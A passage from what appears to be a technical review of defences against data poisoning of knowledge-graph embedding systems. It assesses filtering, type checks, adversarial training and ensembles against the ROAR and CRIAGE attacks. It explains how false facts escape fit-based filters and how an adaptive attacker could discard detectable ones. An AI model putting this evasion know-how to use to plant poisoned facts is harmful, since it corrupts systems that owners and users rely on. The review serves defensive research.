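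For queries about vulnerabilities, raising the share of facts the filter deletes from 10 to 30 per cent lowered the success of ROAR's false facts by 0.23 and accuracy on ordinary queries by 0.21. At 30 per cent, the filter deletes about 299,000 facts from the cybersecurity graph to catch perhaps a hundred false ones, which is in effect a large untargeted deletion attack by the graph's owner.

The false facts are hard to find this way partly because ROAR selects them with the same measure of fit, although it computes the measure with altered vectors. Training on a false fact also improves its fit, so a filter that uses the trained vectors may not flag it. In the CRIAGE error-detection tests, too, picking the fact with the lowest score sometimes did no better than chance.

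Filtering could do even more harm in a sparse graph. Memariani and colleagues suggested that a low-scoring fact in such a graph may be one of the few about its entity. A filter based on fit would probably delete many such facts.

### Type checks, adversarial training and ensembles

A check on entity types would reject most of CRIAGE's published additions, such as the one that treats Amsterdam as a gender. It would do little against ROAR, because the attacker already follows a type rule, and all of ROAR's false facts would pass a check that used the same rule and categories. Type checking is the only defence here that researchers have, in effect, tested against an attacker who knew about it. Xi and colleagues didn't run ROAR without the rule, so it is unclear how much the rule limits the attacker.

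Xi and colleagues also tried adversarial training against misleading evidence. They used ROAR to create deceptive versions of the training queries and trained the system to answer them correctly. This made it harder to plant a chosen answer, especially when the training queries contained more misleading evidence than the attack did. It was much less effective against an attacker who would accept any wrong answer, and it can't stop false facts that work without misleading evidence.

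The attacker did not change tactics in response to the defence in either of these tests. Xi and colleagues note that defences for other machine-learning systems often fail once attackers adapt. For example, an attacker who knew about the filter could discard any false fact that fitted the substitute system's vectors badly.

Minervini and colleagues' adversarial training teaches a model logical rules, which might help some attackers. If a model has learned that "works with" is symmetric, it should infer (Karl, works with, Alice) from (Alice, works with, Karl), and the symmetry attack depends on that inference.

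An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, which might help if an attack affected only some of them. In *Mind The Margins*, Memariani and colleagues found that edits chosen with an ensemble did about as much harm as edits chosen with the target model's own scores. This suggests that models trained on the same poisoned graph may fail together, although Memariani and colleagues didn't test an ensemble as a defence.

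Training models on separate parts of the graph and letting them vote would limit the damage from an attack. With ten parts, one false triple could change at most one vote. But a tenth of WN18RR is about 8,700 triples, which can mention at most 17,400 of its 40,559 entities, so each model would have no training data on more than half of them.
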